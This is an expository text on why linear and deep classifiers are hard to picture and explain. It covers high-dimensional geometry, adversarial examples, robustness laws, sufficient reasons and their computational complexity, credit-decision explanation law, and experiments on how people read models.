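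A deep network's boundary can be close to an image in many more directions than a drawing can show. A single linear threshold unit could not behave like this, because every direction at right angles to its weights runs parallel to its boundary. The difficulty of picturing a deep network's boundary therefore comes from its layers as well as its inputs.

### Too many cases and too many functions

A million grid points were enough to plot the two-input network with ten hidden layers. With 784 pixels as inputs, the same method would require checking 2^784 cases, or about 10^236, even if each pixel could only be black or white. A computer checking a billion billion cases every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

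The number of different rules that a linear threshold unit can compute also grows very fast. For yes-or-no inputs, the exact counts begin as follows:

| Inputs | All possible functions | Linear threshold functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 |

The two functions missing from the first row are XOR and its opposite. With five inputs, only about one function in 45,000 is a linear threshold function.

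Mathematicians count these functions by swapping the roles of cases and weights. A unit with two inputs has two weights and a threshold, which we can treat as a point in three-dimensional space. Each of the four possible cases then defines a plane through the origin that separates the weights that give the case a 1 from those that give it a 0. The four planes cut the space into 14 regions, and all the weights in a region compute the same function. With three inputs, there are eight hyperplanes in four dimensions, so we can no longer draw the regions.

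*Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) proves that, for large d, the number of linear threshold functions of d inputs is very close to 2^(d² − log₂(d!) + 1). For 784 inputs, the exponent is about 608,000. *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (Irmatov, 2020) announced an equivalent formula, but Xie reports that experts found unresolved problems in its proof.

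A wide linear unit is impossible to plot but not especially hard to describe. Although the number of possible functions is enormous, singling out one takes only 608,000 bits, or about 76 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. Xie also shows that, on average, about 2d well-chosen cases with their answers are enough to distinguish a threshold function from every other threshold function on the same inputs. For 784 inputs, that is about 1,568 cases out of 10^236.

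### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To find its usual size, suppose the arrows w and v are lists of d numbers, each chosen at random to be 1 or −1. Both arrows have length √d, so the cosine is w·v divided by d. The sum w·v has d terms, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is √d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of √d/d, or 1/√d. This is also its standard deviation when the arrows are chosen evenly from all possible directions.

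With d = 4 the spread is 0.5, angles of 60 or 120 degrees between such lists are common, and one pair in eight lies along the same line. With d = 784 the spread is 1/28, or about 0.036, and roughly two-thirds of pairs meet at an angle between 88 and 92 degrees. Almost any two unrelated arrows in 784 dimensions are therefore close to being at right angles, which looks like a special case in a drawing.

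This near-perpendicularity affects how far pictures are from the boundary. If the threshold is 0, the distance from a picture to the boundary is the picture's length multiplied by the size of the cosine between the picture and the weights. A picture unrelated to the weights is typically only about 1/28 of its length away. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses near-perpendicularity to show why a small change to the input may change the answer of a linear classifier with many inputs. But training relates the weights to the pictures, so a trained unit's boundary may be further away.

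The number of inputs also affects what happens when we change a case at random. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, shows that if a case with d inputs lies at distance a from a threshold unit's boundary and moves a length r, at least as long as a, in a random direction, the chance that the answer changes is less than e^(−a²d/2r²). If the move is five times as long as the distance to the boundary, the answer changes 37 per cent of the time with four inputs, but less than once in six million attempts with 784. Someone who stands near the wall of a room and takes long steps in random directions will soon hit it, but in 784 dimensions nearly every random step is almost parallel to the boundary.

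### Many tiny changes add up

Suppose that each of the 784 weights is either 1 or −1, and that we change every input by 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is between two and three grey levels out of 256, which people would hardly notice. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every product is positive, and the score rises by 784 × 0.01 = 7.84. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the products cancel, and the score typically shifts by √784 × 0.01 = 0.28.

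| | d = 4 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes follow the signs of the weights | 0.04 | 7.84 |
| Changes have random signs (typical shift) | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Ratio | 2 | 28 |

In a linear model with d inputs, the worst change to the inputs moves the output √d times as far as a typical random change of the same size. This ratio doubles each time the number of inputs quadruples. With four inputs it is only 2, so a random change is a fair guide to the worst one, but with 784 inputs it is 28, and a random change is a very poor guide.

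Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. They argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce such inputs, whereas some researchers had suspected the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. If n weights have an average size of m, and each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn. This rise grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only ε.

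"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" demonstrates this with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability and has the same flat boundary as a linear threshold unit. The model, trained to tell MNIST's 3s from its 7s, misclassified 1.6 per cent of them. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction raised the error rate to 99 per cent. People can still read the altered digits easily, even though 0.25 is not a tiny change, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. The added pattern was based only on the signs of the weights and had no connection that a person could recognise to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

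Spatial intuition fails here even though the model is linear. The original and altered digits look so similar that nobody would guess they are on opposite sides of the boundary. But anyone who has the weights can calculate the most damaging change exactly and explain why it works. Vulnerability to adversarial examples is therefore not the same as opacity, even when both come from having many inputs.

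Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks, which they considered too linear to resist such changes. Rectified linear units, for instance, respond linearly whenever they are on. Changes of 0.25 per pixel, calculated as if the network were linear, made a deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of digits. Training the network on randomly altered digits left the error rate between 86 and 91 per cent, but training it on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9 per cent. They also noted that a network with a hidden layer can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training example, which a linear model cannot do if the examples need different answers.

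### Does the number of inputs cause the vulnerability?

The linear explanation became widely accepted, but *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes that high dimension is essential to it. Its counterexample uses images with only two inputs. Infinitely many lines separate the two classes, and a small change to an image can cross a line tilted close to the data. On this view, adversarial examples exist when the boundary is close to the data, whatever the number of inputs. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also notes experiments in which linear classifiers did not suffer from adversarial examples.

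A calculation supports the objection. If we replace each pixel of a 784-pixel picture with four identical copies, each with a quarter of the original weight, the unit has 3,136 inputs but gives every picture the same score. The maximum shift from changing every pixel by 0.01 also stays the same, because the sizes of the weights add up to the same total. Extra inputs make the unit more vulnerable only if that total grows faster than the gap between typical scores and the threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula does not include this gap.

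Later theorists looked for results that would hold for every classifier. Many of these results relied on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point is close to any region that fills at least half the space. For example, suppose a classifier takes a majority vote over 784 yes-or-no inputs. If the inputs are random, about 95 per cent of cases contain between 364 and 420 yeses. In those cases, changing at most 29 inputs, fewer than 4 per cent, reverses the answer.

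In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial dataset of points on concentric high-dimensional spheres. They proved that, for any model, the error rate limits how far the average point can be from the nearest mistake. The networks they trained came close to this limit. For this dataset, even a small error rate implies vulnerability to adversarial examples, and the details of the network make little difference.

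Real images may not satisfy the assumptions behind proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested one assumption, that each class of images is spread fairly evenly through the space. They estimated the volume each class occupies and found that it shrank at least exponentially as resolution increased. With their estimates, one well-known theorem's lower bound on the probability of adversarial examples is negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees that they exist.

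To measure what happens in practice, they then shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks on three collections of images, with and without defences against attack. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the average squared change per input enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images, which the networks had to match to the generators that made them.

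Copying pixels alone could not produce this result in a linear unit, because it leaves the average squared change the same. The larger pictures contain fine detail that the smaller ones lack, and the networks may be relying on it. One of the four network designs resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, yet the change needed to fool its undefended version still fell more than sixfold on the food photographs. The number of inputs to the network itself cannot explain that drop. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks' design.

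The contrast between random and deliberate changes also appears in real networks. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found small adversarial changes for about 90 per cent of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to five times as large as the adversarial change. These caused misclassification for only 2.6 per cent of the images. Someone who tests a network only with random changes could easily conclude, wrongly, that the boundary is far away.

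At ten times the size, random changes fooled the networks on 41 per cent of the vulnerable images. If the boundary were flat, Kůrková's bound would limit this to fewer than one image in 2,000. Either the networks' boundaries curve around the images, as Paiton and colleagues' measurements would suggest, or Sutton and colleagues' attack often missed the closest point of the boundary. A flat boundary therefore helps explain why random tests miss adversarial examples, but it does not accurately describe a trained network's boundary.

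### The size of the network matters too

In Kůrková's results for whole networks, the number of inputs affects resistance to random changes much more than the number of units does. For a layer of N threshold units, the upper limit on the chance that a random change alters the output is N·e^(−a²d/2r²), where a is the distance to the nearest unit's hyperplane. Doubling the number of units doubles this limit, while doubling the number of inputs squares the exponential factor, which makes it far smaller. Kůrková derived similar limits for deep networks of rectified linear units, and these limits don't depend on how the units are arranged into layers.

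Network size matters more for worst-case changes. A function's Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes, so a model with a small constant cannot react strongly to a small change. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, for a broad class of data and models with d inputs, fitting the training data smoothly takes d times as many parameters as merely fitting it. As *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) states the result, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p). Keeping the constant small therefore requires roughly nd parameters, or about 47 million for MNIST's 60,000 training pictures.

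In this formula, more inputs make a sensitive model harder to avoid, and more parameters make it easier to avoid. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m units has about md parameters, so the lower limit on its sensitivity becomes √(n/m), which depends on the number of examples n and the width of the hidden layer m, but not on the number of inputs. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) attributes this version to a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj. Sensitivity, which people often attribute to high dimension, therefore also depends on the network's size.

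*The Price of Robustness* (2026) also finds that classifiers need about nd parameters to be both accurate on their training data and stable. But this figure depends on assumptions about the data. Bubeck and Sellke's proof requires a strong form of concentration. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* weakens this requirement but adds a condition on the models. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that about n parameters may be enough for more general data, which for MNIST would be 60,000 instead of 47 million. Even where the larger figure applies, it is only a minimum. A network with 47 million parameters is large enough to fit the data smoothly, but training may still produce a sensitive fit.

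## Why a long weighted sum gives no short reason

Someone who cannot picture a boundary may still want to know why a particular case fell on one side of it. A refused borrower, for example, could act on a sentence such as "the lender refused you because you have no savings and started your job last month". Computer scientists have defined this kind of reason exactly. For linear threshold units, they can also quickly find the shortest reason, but it can still be hundreds of items long.

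### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a model's answer is a set of input values that guarantees the answer whatever the other inputs are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet et al., 2020) gives the example of a journal whose software rejects a submission because it has more than ten pages and a font size below 11 points. Nothing else about the submission could have changed the result. The full list of inputs is always a sufficient reason, so only shorter ones are informative.

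Take a unit with four yes-or-no inputs, weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and a threshold of 6. If all four inputs are 1, the score is 11 and the unit outputs 1. To find a smallest sufficient reason, first work out how far the score would fall if each input flipped to 0. Here the falls are simply the weights. Then fix the inputs one at a time, starting with the largest fall, and after each step assume the worst about the rest:

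1. With nothing fixed, the other inputs could all be 0, and the score could be as low as 0.
2. With the first input fixed at 1, the lowest possible score is 5, which is still below the threshold.
3. With the second input fixed at 1 as well, the lowest possible score is 8, so the answer is safe.

The first two inputs are therefore a sufficient reason, and no single input is enough.

If the answer is 0, a reason must fix enough inputs to keep the score below the threshold. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which gives a score of 5. Flipping the first input would raise the score by 5, and flipping the fourth would raise it by 1. Flipping the second or third would lower it, so the reason doesn't need to fix them. With nothing fixed, the highest possible score is 11. Fixing the first input at 0 reduces this maximum to 6, which still reaches the threshold. Also fixing the fourth at 0 reduces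 it to 5, which is below the threshold, so the shortest reason is that the first and fourth inputs are both 0.

This procedure is greedy, meaning that it always takes the largest available step and never undoes one. Barceló and colleagues prove that it always finds a smallest sufficient reason, although greedy procedures often miss the best solution. The inputs of a linear unit do not interact, so fixing one improves the worst possible score by the same amount whichever others are already fixed. Taking the largest improvements first therefore uses the fewest inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the main task is to sort 10,000 numbers, which takes a computer a few milliseconds.

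A case can have several sufficient reasons. When all four inputs are 1, the first input is enough with any one of the others (5 + 3 = 8, 5 + 2 = 7 or 5 + 1 = 6). The second, third and fourth are also enough without it (3 + 2 + 1 = 6). This last reason is longer than the others, but it stops being sufficient if we drop any of its inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call such a reason subset-minimal, and reserve "cardinally minimal" for reasons of the smallest possible size. No input appears in all four reasons, so calling any one of them the reason for the answer would be misleading.

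### A vote with 1,001 voters

A unit with 1,001 yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 501 computes a majority vote. If we fix only 500 yes votes, the other 501 votes could all be no, and the result would change. Guaranteeing a yes therefore takes 501 fixed yes votes, and by the same argument, guaranteeing a no takes 501 fixed no votes. Every sufficient reason for either result includes at least 501 inputs, even if the vote was unanimous.

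The choice among these reasons is also arbitrary. If 600 people vote yes, any 501 of them form a smallest sufficient reason, and there are about 10^115 ways to choose them. The greedy procedure quickly returns one of these lists, but which one depends only on how it breaks ties.

Unequal weights shorten the reason only modestly. If 784 weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 0, and the threshold lets half of all possible cases through, the reason for a typical case still has to fix just over 300 inputs. Nearly half of the total weight usually counts against the answer already, so the reason has to include all but the lightest inputs that support the answer.

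Still, a majority vote isn't opaque. "600 of the 1,001 voted yes, and 501 were needed" explains the result completely. This isn't a sufficient reason in the technical sense, because it gives a total and not the values of particular inputs, but it is informative because all votes count the same, so it doesn't matter who cast them. When the weights all differ, the corresponding explanation is "your score was 600 and the threshold was 501", which doesn't help a refused applicant understand the decision. A linear unit with no short sufficient reason is therefore hard to explain only if there is also no other short description of what its inputs have in common.

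### Burrell's spam filter

The sociologist Jenna Burrell examined a more realistic linear model in *How the machine 'thinks'*, the 2016 paper that lists the sources of opacity mentioned earlier. The model was a spam filter with one input for each of 1,899 words, set to 1 if the word appeared in the email and 0 otherwise. It was a linear support vector machine, a linear threshold unit trained to find a boundary with a wide gap on both sides.

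Anyone can print and sort the weights of such a filter. The largest weight, about 0.50, belonged to "our", followed by "click", "remov", "guarante" and "visit", with weights falling to about 0.37. The software cuts off word endings so that "remove" and "removed" count as the same word. Most of these words suggest advertising, but "our" is one of the most common words in English, and few people would name it first when asked to describe spam.

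Burrell then tested the filter on an advance-fee scam, in which a stranger, often supposedly from Nigeria, offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving it. People recognise these emails by their story. The filter has no input for the story, and its weight for "Nigeria" was close to zero. It classified the email as spam because of ordinary words that also appear in many honest emails. When Burrell removed a few of these words, the filter let the email through, although the scam was the same.

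Inspecting single weights still had some use here. Someone worried that the filter penalised every email about Nigeria could look up the weight for "Nigeria" and see that the word itself wasn't penalised. In Lipton's terms, the filter is decomposable. But the single weights don't explain why this email, with all its words, counted as spam.

The usual remedy is to list the ten words in the email that contributed most. Burrell objected that such a list gives an incomplete understanding at best, and false reassurance at worst. Suppose an email has ten words with weights of 0.3 and 200 words with weights of 0.02. The top ten supply 3 points and the other 200 supply 4, so the list leaves out more than half of the evidence even though it includes every heavily weighted word. Søgaard's argument about ever longer film reviews also depends on how many words contribute to one verdict.

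A sufficient reason for a spam verdict would be even longer than the list of words in the email. Words typical of legitimate mail have negative weights, and adding enough of them to the email would reverse the verdict. A reason that guarantees the verdict must therefore also include the absence of such words, possibly hundreds of them, and no recipient would recognise the result as an explanation.

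### Reasons that nearly always hold

Part of the problem is that a sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, even an absurd one like an email containing every word typical of legitimate mail. According to Bassan and colleagues, critics have long complained that this can make reasons excessively long or uninformative. The usual solution is to require only that the answer stays the same with a high probability δ when the other inputs take random values. This is called a δ-sufficient reason, and when δ = 1 it is an ordinary sufficient reason.

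In the four-input example with all inputs equal to 1, suppose each unfixed input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With nothing fixed, 8 of the 16 cases reach the threshold, so the probability is 1/2. Fixing the first input raises it to 7/8, because the only failure is when the other three are all 0. Fixing the second as well raises it to 1. A person who accepts 7/8 needs only one input instead of two.

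*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes a loan decision in which a strict sufficient reason might need six conditions, such as account age, citizenship, income and length of employment. Two of them, income and debt-to-income ratio, might be enough if the applicant accepts that 2 per cent of people who meet both would get a different decision.

The reduction can be much larger. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a linear unit with 1,000 inputs, a threshold of 1,250, one weight of 1,000 and 999 weights of 1. When every input is 1, the smallest sufficient reason has 251 inputs: the heavy one and any 250 of the others. But if the heavy input is fixed and the rest are random, about half of the light inputs will be 1, roughly twice as many as the unit needs. Fixing the heavy input alone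 therefore gives the same answer with a probability above 0.999999.

A majority vote has no heavily weighted input, but its reasons also become shorter if they only need to make the outcome highly probable. With 1,001 voters, fixing about 50 yes votes gives a yes with 95 per cent probability, because the remaining votes nearly cancel out. A probability of 0.999999 takes about 140 votes. With 10,001 voters, a 95 per cent reason takes about 160. The length of a 95 per cent reason grows only with the square root of the number of voters, whereas a strict reason needs more than half of them. A list of 50 names is still a poor explanation, since people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, according to a classic estimate from psychology that Koriche and colleagues cite.

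The length of the shortest reason can depend heavily on the exact guarantee it must meet. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for some linear units with d inputs, slightly raising the guaranteed probability δ makes the shortest reason nearly √d times as long. A company that can give its customers a one-line reason with a 95 per cent guarantee may need a full page to guarantee 96 per cent.

These results also depend on what "random" means. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that the greedy ranking still picks the best inputs when every unfixed input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. They point out that their argument fails if some inputs are more likely to be 1 than others. For example, a heavy input that is almost always 1 hardly needs fixing. Real inputs are also correlated. An email that contains "click" probably contains other advertising words, so a few words may predict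 the verdict very reliably. The reason would then be short partly because of how people write advertisements, and not only because of how the filter weighs words.

### What a computer can find out

The greedy procedure is fast because it treats the inputs one by one. In a deep network, an input's contribution depends on the other inputs, so the inputs can't be ranked this way. Barceló and colleagues used this difference to make precise the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They took four questions a person might ask about a model's answer and compared how hard it is for a computer to answer them for each kind of model. Both kinds had yes-or-no inputs, and the networks used rectified linear units.

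| Question | Linear threshold unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that must change to alter the answer? | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these input values guarantee the answer? | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of input values that guarantees the answer? | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give a 1? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

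"Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In the first row, the solution is a set of changes, and checking it takes one run of the network. For the coNP-complete problem in the second row, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that there isn't one. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder than both, since researchers expect it to stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and researchers consider them harder still.

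The first question has a greedy solution for linear units too. When all the inputs of the four-input unit are 1, the method changes its answer by flipping inputs in order of how much each flip lowers the score, largest first. Flipping the first input leaves a score of 6, which still reaches the threshold. Flipping the second as well leaves 3, which does not, so at least two flips are needed.

The last row is the exception to the common belief, because linear units do no better than networks there. Counting the cases that reach a threshold means counting the combinations of weights whose sum reaches it. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard when the weights are long, unrelated numbers. Barceló and colleagues show that linear units regain their advantage under milder conditions. If the weights are whole numbers of modest size, a computer can go through the inputs one at a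 time, tallying how many combinations produce each total. For 1,000 weights between 0 and 100, there are at most 100,001 totals. Good approximations are also fast for linear units with any weights. For multilayer networks, small whole-number weights do not make the exact count any easier, and there is probably no fast method that always gives a good approximation.

Decision trees do not rank clearly above or below linear units in this comparison. Most people consider trees easy to read, and counting is fast for a tree, but finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues therefore conclude that the ranking of models depends on the question.

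They also showed that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The standard categories cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hard entries in the table are already hard for networks with only a few layers. They therefore used a finer classification, which treats the number of changed inputs as small. The proof limits the number of digits in each weight and relies on an unproven but widely held assumption about that classification.

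These results bear on Levin's claim. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only 1,048,576 possible cases, however deep it is, so a computer can store the answer for each case and use the table to answer all four questions. The questions become hard only when a network has many inputs. For the first three to be hard, the network must also have the interactions that hidden layers create, because a linear unit with 10,000 inputs still allows the greedy shortcut.

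Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability. Because it concerns the worst case, many real networks may be easier to analyse than the table suggests. It also measures how hard an explanation is to find, not how hard it is to use. By this measure, the majority vote is highly interpretable on the first three questions, although the reason that the computer quickly finds has 501 items. A person may get no usable reason from either a long weighted sum or a deep network. A computer can find the sum's shortest reason and show that it is too long, while the network may have a short reason that nobody can find.

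### Approximate and general reasons

Allowing reasons to fail occasionally makes them shorter but harder to compute, because finding one now requires calculating how often it fails, which is the counting problem again. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that even for linear units, no fast method can always find the exact length of the shortest δ-sufficient reason unless the hard counting problems can also be solved fast, which is extremely unlikely.

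They avoided the difficulty by treating δ as approximate too. A bank customer who asks for a reason that holds for 95 per cent of applicants will hardly mind if it holds for 94.9997 per cent. Their method ranks the inputs greedily and picks a random target close to the requested δ. It then finds the right number of inputs by repeatedly halving the range, using random cases at each step to estimate the probability that the reason holds. Because the target is random, the true probability is unlikely to be too close to it to be distinguished from it by sampling. The running time is roughly proportional to the number of inputs, but accurate estimates require many random cases. For a model with 500 inputs, a margin of 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, each step takes more than a hundred million.

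Linear models were the first class of models with a positive result of this kind. In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this result was still the main one. For neural networks and decision trees, earlier researchers had shown that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a reason whose length is within a factor of d^0.99 of the shortest, where d is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, that factor is about 730, so such a method might list almost every input when a single one would be enough.

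Koriche and colleagues propose explaining a case with a short weighted sum instead of a set of inputs. The sum has at most a chosen number of non-zero weights and matches the model's output for that case. Unlike a set of inputs, it shows how much each input mattered and in which direction. An applicant with an interest rate of 8 per cent might learn that a low debt ratio took 3 points off the rate and a short credit history added 11. But they prove that finding the best such sum for a neural network is at least as hard as finding the best set of inputs.

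A person may also want a global sufficient reason, which is a set of inputs whose values determine the answer in every case. Linear units lose their advantage here. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that just checking whether a set is a global sufficient reason is coNP-hard, even for a perceptron.

An input's weight is the amount it adds to the score, but we can't tell from the weight alone whether the input can ever change the answer. In the four-input unit, the lightest input has a weight of 1, so it matters only if the other three add up to exactly 5, one short of the threshold. They can, as 5 or as 3 + 2. If we raise the threshold to 7, they would have to add up to 6, which no combination of 5, 3 and 2 does. The fourth input then never affects the answer, although its weight has not changed. With three other inputs, we can check all eight combinations, but with a thousand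 inputs and unrelated, many-digit weights, there is no known fast way to find out whether any combination falls short of the threshold by no more than the weight of the input we are checking.

Global reasons also tend to be too long to be useful. Bassan and colleagues note that they often include nearly all the inputs, since an input can be left out only if it is completely redundant. They prove that if a reason only has to work with probability δ on average over a fixed collection of cases, a computer can quickly find a subset-minimal reason for any model, including a neural network, although the same task for a single case remains NP-hard.

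The difference arises because fixing another input never makes the average worse, but it can make a single case worse. Suppose the four-input unit, with its original threshold of 6, receives the inputs 1, 0, 1 and 1 and outputs 1. With nothing fixed, the probability of a 1 is 1/2. If we fix the second input at its actual value of 0, the probability drops to 3/8, because that value counts against the answer. A search that adds or removes one input at a time can therefore go wrong when it looks for the reason for a single case, which is the kind of reason someone turned down for a loan needs.

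### Laws that require reasons

Some laws require companies to give such reasons. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons, and the official commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can follow this advice and still explain the refusal accurately if its model relies on a few heavily weighted inputs. If the refusal is the sum of 300 small contributions, four reasons have the same fault as Burrell's top ten words.

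The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who are subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice decided whether a formula is enough. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached her score, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

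An Austrian court found in 2019 that this reply did not allow CK to understand her score. Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to the city's administrative court. A court-appointed expert said Dun & Bradstreet should disclose at least the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the firm should also provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The administrative court had reason to be suspicious, because the information CK had received indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

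On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. A company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

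A linear model's list of weights is a formula, and the instruction to multiply each weight by the matching item of a person's data and add up the products describes every step. Disclosing all of this for a model with a thousand inputs would therefore make the calculation checkable, but it would not satisfy the right to an explanation. The judgment is less clear about short formulas because it mentions only complex ones. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), omits that qualification and refers to the mere communication of an algorithm, but it is not binding. The lender's rule with two inputs seems intelligible, provided that the applicant also receives their own figures and the threshold.

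The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. This resembles the first question in Barceló and colleagues' table, and the answer can be much shorter than a sufficient reason. If 501 of 1,001 inputs count towards a refusal, a sufficient reason has 501 items, but changing one of them reverses the decision. The advantage shrinks for clear refusals. With 600 inputs counting towards refusal, 100 of them would have to change, and giving the applicant the total would be more honest.

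Finding the smallest change that reverses a deep network's decision is NP-complete, but a company can give a true explanation without it. It can search for any modest change that reverses the decision and confirm it by running the network once on the altered data. Verifying that certain facts guaranteed the refusal is much harder, because the company would have to show that no combination of the other inputs would have reversed it.

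## Experiments on how many inputs people can handle

Søgaard used intuition to judge whether enlarging a model had made it opaque, and Levin did the same for the single unit with ten thousand inputs. Other researchers have shown people models and measured how well they could work out, predict or correct the answers. The models were small, and none of the linear ones had more than eight inputs, so the experiments did not directly test how people handle units with thousands.

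### Guessing what a model will predict

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total, preregistering their hypotheses for each one before collecting the data. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

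Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. For some participants the model used only bathrooms and floor area, and for others it used all eight. Some saw the model's weights (the "clear" version), while others saw a black box. Both models gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights, and the researchers picked ordinary apartments for which the two predictions agreed after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Differences in people's behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model rather than from its predictions.

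After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured the average gap between the guess and the model's prediction. The first experiment used real New York prices, which averaged $1.2 million, and the second used those prices divided by ten to bring them closer to ordinary American prices.

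| Version of the model | Average error, New York prices | Average error, prices divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $26,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, people guessed best with the clear two-feature model. In both experiments, they did worst with the clear eight-feature model, behind both black boxes. The researchers had not predicted this and found it when they went back to the data. With New York prices, seeing the weights reduced the average error by $74,000 when there were two weights and increased it by $22,000 when there were eight.

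The second of these effects is odd, because the clear eight-feature display contained everything needed to calculate the prediction. Anyone who calculated it correctly would have been within $50,000 of the rounded figure. Most participants must have estimated instead, even with two features, and their flat fee meant they got no extra pay for careful arithmetic. The experiments therefore measure what people take in from a display with ordinary effort, not simulatability, which allows a person reasonable time to do the whole calculation.

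People with a black box could rely on the prices they had seen during practice, whereas those who saw the eight weights may have attempted a sum they could not finish in their heads. One weight was also puzzling. The model subtracted money for each additional room, because the total number of rooms overlaps with the bedroom and bathroom counts. Some of the error may come from this weight and not from the number of weights.

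These results are consistent with Levin's narrow claim. The clear model had no layers or interactions, and raising the number of inputs from two to eight doubled people's error. But each added input also added a weight, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of more inputs from the effect of more parameters. Two input counts are also too few to predict people's error with ten thousand inputs.

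### Overlooking a model's mistakes

People who could predict the two-feature model well did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs. For ordinary apartments, their own estimates differed from the model's by an average of $155,000, compared with $151,000 for the black-box group. Participants with any version of the model estimated prices better than a group without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

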